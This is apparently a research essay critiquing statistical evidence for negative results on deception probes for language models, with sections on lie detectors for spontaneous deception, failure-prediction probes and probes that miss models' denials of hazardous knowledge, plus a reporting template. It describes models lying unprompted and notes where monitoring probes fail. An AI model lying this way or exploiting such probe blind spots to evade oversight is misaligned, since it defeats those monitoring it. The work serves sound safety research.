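Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, trained deception probes on GemmaScope features in a larger Gemma 2 model and report that these features "perform similarly to dense hidden states" (ordinary activations). This suggests the problem may lie more with the labels than with the SAEs. But saying that two methods perform similarly is also a negative claim, and it needs a margin like any other.

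Google DeepMind's 2025 result is easier to defend. SAEs did worse than plain linear probes at detecting harmful intent in unfamiliar prompts, and an ordinary significance test can establish a difference like that. The result doesn't establish that SAE features carry no information about harmful intent, which would require an upper limit on how well any probe on those features performs. The two findings are compatible, since one concerns harmful intent and the other deception. Both give a laboratory a reason to prefer the plain probe for monitoring, because it needs no SAE and neither study found that the SAE did better.

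### Lies that nobody asked for

*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) uses lie detectors to choose which training answers get an expensive check. The lead author on *Telling FIBS* also worked on this paper. Each detector is a logistic regression on activations from the model's middle layer at the end of an answer. The researchers trained it on DolusChat, a dataset of about 65,000 prompts, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer. On answers like those in its training data, its AUROC was above 0.98.

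Humans or other models had written those answers, so the data are "off-policy". For "on-policy" data, Llama models wrote their own truthful and deceptive answers to the same prompts. Most of the deceptive answers followed an added instruction to deceive, but 27% to 29% came without one. On such spontaneous deception, the off-policy detectors scored an AUROC of 0.53 in a set of 122 deceptive answers and 0.54 in a set of 271, which looks like chance.

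If each deceptive answer and its honest partner count as one independent comparison, the 95% intervals for the AUROC are about 0.44 to 0.62 for the smaller set and 0.48 to 0.60 for the larger. An equivalence test uses the 90% intervals, whose upper limits are 0.604 and 0.590, so only the larger set supports the claim that the AUROC is below 0.60. Comparing every deceptive answer with every honest one would narrow the intervals by about 18%, and both sets would then support the claim.

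Detectors trained on the models' own answers scored 0.72 and 0.61 on spontaneous deception. By the same method, their 95% intervals are about 0.64 to 0.80 and 0.55 to 0.67, and both exclude 0.5. The activations therefore carry some information about spontaneous deception that the off-policy detectors missed. Those detectors' scores of 0.53 and 0.54 don't show that probes are unable to detect unprompted lies.

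The labels may also be less accurate for these answers than for the rest. GPT-4o-mini judged the on-policy answers, with instructions that count leaving out an important detail as deception. Such an omission is probably deliberate if the model was told to deceive, but it may be careless if the model was not. In another part of the study, GPT-4o judged answers with much the same instructions and agreed with human labels 86% of the time. If 14% of the labels in each group were wrong, and the errors were unrelated to the detector's score, the upper limit of 0.59 would rise to about 0.625.

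Some of the published examples suggest that such errors occur. In one, a hotel manager's assistant has to summarise security incidents, and the sensitive fact is that hackers have reached guests' data through a software update. The first item in the answer reports that a software update exposed guests' data, including that of people in clinical trials, yet the answer is labelled "deceptive". The detector scored it 0.173, on a scale where 1 means deceptive, and that low score may well be correct.

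Hollinsworth and colleagues make a different negative claim in their abstract, that a laboratory can drop its expensive human labellers from part of the training "without a statistically significant increase in deception". With a sensitive detector, about 10–20% of answers were undetected lies either way. Each model was tested on 200 prompts, so if two training runs both produced 15% undetected lies, and the prompts were the only source of error, the data would exclude only increases of more than about 6 percentage points. This comparison couldn't rule out a rise from 15% to 20%, which would mean a third more undetected lies. Pooling several runs would lower the 6-point limit, but readers can't infer any limit from the word "significant". The researchers are more careful in an appendix, where they warn that some non-significant tests on small groups are "underpowered rather than … positive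 evidence of equality".

### Predicting wrong answers

In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) gave models multi-step arithmetic problems and secretly replaced an earlier result with a wrong one. Linear probes detected the corrupted context with an AUROC above 0.98 in all five cases (four models, one of them in two modes). The same probes had AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.53 when predicting which corrupted problems would end in a wrong answer, and the researchers call them "uninformative about final answer correctness" in the abstract.

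The paper gives no intervals for these figures, but a reader can estimate the sample sizes. Each model produced 258 traces under three conditions, which fits 86 problems, and the accuracies of 29.1%, 27.9%, 12.8% and 1.2% all correspond to whole numbers of problems out of 86. A failure counts only if the model solved the uncorrupted version, and no model solved more than about 27, so each model had at most about 27 failures for each kind of corrupted prompt.

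With 27 failures and 59 other traces, the 90% interval extends 0.11 either side of the estimate. For Llama-3.1-8B, which had the highest AUROC, it would run from 0.42 to 0.64, or from 0.37 to 0.69 with ten failures, which may be more realistic. The result is inconclusive for every model. The five results average 0.50, so together they are better evidence than any one of them. If they were independent and each had ten failures, the 90% interval for the average would be 0.43 to 0.57, which is inside the margin. But the models probably saw the same problems, and two of the results come from the same weights.

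The labels are a more serious problem, because the paper's formula puts every corrupted trace that isn't a failure into the comparison group, including traces from problems the model got wrong both with and without the corruption. For Qwen3-4B in its standard mode, at least 37 of these "non-failures" were wrong answers, so the AUROC doesn't measure how well the probe predicts correctness. Elsewhere, the paper describes the comparison group as traces that "recovered". If that means only traces from problems the model solved without the corruption, at most 27 traces remain in total, and the 90% interval extends about 0.19 on either side.

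Some of the comparison figures also look odd. For both Llama models, peak uncertainty about the next word has an AUROC of exactly 0.500, both for detecting corruption and for predicting failure. A score that varies freely would rarely give 0.500 to three decimal places in every case. The measure may never have varied, like the self-reports in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*.

Even a large sample would support only a narrow claim here. The researchers had trained the probes to detect corruption, and every trace in the second test was corrupted, so most of the scores were probably near the top of the range. A probe trained on the outcome might do better. The researchers also applied these probes to the prompt, before the model had written its answer. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) reports that a probe for errors in Mistral-7B-Instruct worked best at the tokens of the exact answer.

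Goel and colleagues also describe one use of the probe as the only "strictly non-breaking" policy. It samples several continuations and keeps the one that looks least corrupted. In Llama-3.1-8B, this policy rescued four wrong answers and broke no right ones. If this model was tested on 65 traces, the number listed for Qwen2.5-3B, and about 16 answers were right to begin with, the data would rule out only breakage rates above 17%. The paper's ethics statement sensibly warns against presenting such interventions as strictly safe.

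In *Intention Collapse*, Vera (2026) trained probes to predict, from a model's activations just before the first word of its answer, whether the answer would be correct. For Mistral-7B on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the AUROC was 0.57, with a 95% interval from 0.37 to 0.79.

Vera's interval is wide, and it should probably be wider. Vera used 200 problems and held out 40 for the test. Mistral solved only 11%, so the test contained four or five correct answers. The standard error formula for a useless probe then gives an interval of roughly 0.28 to 0.86. Vera used a bootstrap, which tends to produce intervals that are too narrow with so few positive examples.

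The training data were just as limited, with about 13 correct answers among 120. The probe had tens of thousands of inputs and fitted its training data perfectly. In an idealised model with 4,096 equally noisy inputs, suppose the signal is strong enough for the best possible probe to reach an AUROC of 0.98. The simplest linear probe, trained on 13 correct and 107 wrong answers, would reach about 0.63. The observed 0.57 is therefore compatible with a strong signal that the probe had too few examples to find.

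On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice questions, Mistral answered 68% correctly, and the probe's AUROC was 0.86 (95% interval 0.75 to 0.95). This is a rough positive control because it shows the same method can find a signal when right and wrong answers are both common. It also rules out any general claim that activations before an answer don't predict its correctness.

Vera makes no such claim. It says only that probes beat chance "in a subset of settings". Of the 17 combinations of model, benchmark and prompt with an interval, 11 have an AUROC interval that includes 0.5. All 11 intervals also include 0.60, so none of them shows that the signal is absent. In one of these 11 combinations, a probe trained on shuffled labels scored 0.60 while the real probe scored 0.50, which gives some idea of the noise.

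### Denying dangerous knowledge

Moustafa and colleagues also tested whether probes trained on other kinds of lie can detect lies about harmful subjects. In one test, the user asks Mistral-Small-3.1-24B whether it knows how to carry out a hazardous task. The answer counts as a lie if the model denies knowledge that it has shown elsewhere. A standard linear probe flagged at most 1% of these lies. The researchers conclude that how easily probes detect deception depends substantially on the training data and the type of lie.

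The probe's AUROC was 0.14 at one layer and 0.13 at a deeper one. A claim that the probe's alarms miss these lies would be well supported, since even with only 20 lies and 20 honest answers, the 90% interval around 0.14 would end at about 0.24. But a claim that the probe's score doesn't track these lies would be badly wrong, because honest answers outscored lies in 86% of pairs. Reversing the score would give a fairly good detector for this kind of lie.

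The paper's averages hide how far individual results were from chance. The linear probe's eight AUROCs, from four tests at each of two layers, range from 0.13 to 0.84 and differ from 0.5 by 0.23 on average, but their mean is 0.47, which looks like chance. A more flexible probe, which can also use products of pairs of inputs, had a higher AUROC than the linear one in three of the eight cases. In all three, both probes scored below 0.5, so the higher score was only closer to guessing.

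When the researchers trained probes on half of the hazardous-knowledge test and scored them on the other half, the probes reached 0.94 and 0.95, so the activations clearly contain information about the label. But that information may not be about deception. If most of the honest answers admit to the knowledge, the label nearly coincides with whether the model said yes or no, which anyone can see from the transcript. A probe that only detects whether the model said no could then be mistaken for a lie detector. A better test would include questions where the model doesn't know the answer and honestly says so.

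### Verdicts and better wordings

The table gives 90% intervals, calculated with the assumptions above where the papers have none.

| Claim | Sample | Estimate and 90% interval | Excluded | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled deception features are mostly silent during lies (DeLeeuw and colleagues) | Number of transcripts not given, no honest answers | None | Activation rates above 10%, if a feature was silent in 30 of 30 games | Inconclusive |
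| Steering over 100 features does not control lying (DeLeeuw and colleagues) | Runs per feature not given | None | Almost nothing, if each feature had one run | Inconclusive for most features, contradicted for one |
| Off-policy detectors barely separate spontaneous deception from honesty (Hollinsworth and colleagues) | 122 and 271 pairs | 0.53 (0.46 to 0.60) and 0.54 (0.49 to 0.59) | AUROCs above 0.604 and 0.590 | Supported at 0.60 in the larger set, just short in the smaller |
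| A corruption probe does not predict failure (Goel and colleagues) | At most 27 failures per model | 0.47 to 0.53 (at best 0.11 either side) | AUROCs above about 0.64, at best | Inconclusive for each model |
| Activations before the answer barely predict success on GSM8K (a possible reading of Vera) | 4 or 5 right answers, 35 or 36 wrong | 0.57 (0.33 to 0.81) | AUROCs above 0.81 | Inconclusive |
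| Probes trained on other lies miss denials of hazardous knowledge (a possible reading of Moustafa and colleagues) | 20 of each kind, assumed | 0.14 (0.04 to 0.24) | AUROCs above 0.24 | Supported for alarms, contradicted as "no association" |

None of these has a sample to match Ferrara's 11,216 pairs, whose result is still the tightest bound, though only for a model's yes-or-no answer about its own activations. The claims in the table could be reworded like this:

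- **Labelled features:** "In [number] lies from one scripted game, features labelled for deception were active in [number]. We did not measure how often they are active on honest answers."
- **Steering:** "Suppressing any one of about 100 features did not stop the lie in [number] runs each. Turning up one feature caused lying."
- **Spontaneous deception:** "Detectors trained on other authors' answers had AUROCs of 0.53 and 0.54, and we can exclude values above 0.61. Detectors trained on the model's own answers did better."
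- **Failure prediction:** "A probe trained to detect corruption had an AUROC near 0.5 for failures, but with at most 27 failures per model we cannot exclude 0.64."
- **GSM8K:** "The test set contained too few correct answers to show whether activations predict success."
- **Hazardous knowledge:** "On this probe, lies about hazardous knowledge score lower than honest answers, so its alarms miss them."

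### A reporting template

Seven short entries would give readers what they need to check a negative claim. Here they are for the off-policy lie detector.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | High scores do not separate spontaneous deception from honesty well enough to serve as an alarm |
| Population | Answers by the Llama models to DolusChat prompts, without an instruction to deceive |
| Margin and reason | AUROC of 0.60, because a weaker alarm would catch under 2.4% of lies at 1% false alarms if scores are normal |
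| Independent units | 122 and 271 prompts, with one deceptive and one honest answer each |
| Interval | 90% intervals of 0.456 to 0.604 and 0.490 to 0.590 |
| Positive control | AUROC above 0.98 on answers like the training data, but no control with a signal as weak as 0.60 |
| Label check | An audit of spontaneous cases by people who cannot see the scores. If 14% of labels are wrong, the limit of 0.590 becomes 0.625 |

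The margin in this example was set after the results were known, so a careful author would call the upper ends exclusion bounds. The entries also show that the control is too easy and the labels need an audit, which a sentence such as "the detector performs near chance" would hide.

### Does this ask too much of negative results?

The template burdens people who report failures more than people who report successes, and researchers may fairly object to this. The difference in sample size is small. The positive control does add work, but it matters more for null results because broken code usually produces a null result.

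Positive claims also need checks, and often lack them. DeLeeuw and colleagues report that, across 149 prompts, unlabelled SAE features separated responses that carried out an insider trade from refusals. They ranked about 65,000 features by how much the two groups differed and displayed the top ones on the same responses. Even if the responses had been assigned to the two groups at random, about 65 features would differ at the 0.001 level. The labels of the top features include "Trade execution code patterns", so the separation may reflect only that one group of responses contains a trade. This claim needs to be tested on fresh data, just as the claim about silent features needs to be tested on honest answers.

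Higher standards could also keep failures out of print, which is a more serious worry. If reviewers demand an equivalence test for every null result, people with 40 answers may publish nothing, and the literature will mostly report probes that work. The template should therefore govern how a claim is worded, and reviewers should accept results that are labeled as inconclusive. Vera published the intervals that include chance along with the others, and *Before the Choice* largely reports inconclusive tests. Such results are also more useful when they are reported as estimates with intervals, because others can then pool them, which they can't do with the phrase "near chance". If the two sets of spontaneous deception are similar enough to pool, their average AUROC is 0.54 with a 90% interval of 0.50 to 0.58, so together they support a limit of 0.60 that the smaller set couldn't support alone.

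Supporters of a method could also abuse these standards by responding to every negative result with the claim that a smaller effect might still exist, since the data don't rule it out. They should have to name a use for a probe that weak. If nobody would use a probe with an AUROC of 0.52, a study doesn't need to rule one out.

The other common objection is that all this slows exploratory work. DeLeeuw and colleagues had no budget for computing and lost some of their records when a free service closed, so a rule requiring 571 examples per class might have stopped them. But most of what their paper lacks would have cost little. Counting transcripts is free, and a set of honest answers would have cost about as much as the set of lies.

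Small tests are also good for deciding what to try next. With 20 deceptive and 20 honest answers, a significance test will detect a probe with a true AUROC of 0.85 more than 99% of the time, though it will miss most weaker ones. A team looking for a strong signal can drop every probe that fails. If it later publishes the failures, it should add that it tested each probe on 20 answers of each kind, so that a team that could use a weaker probe knows to retest them.
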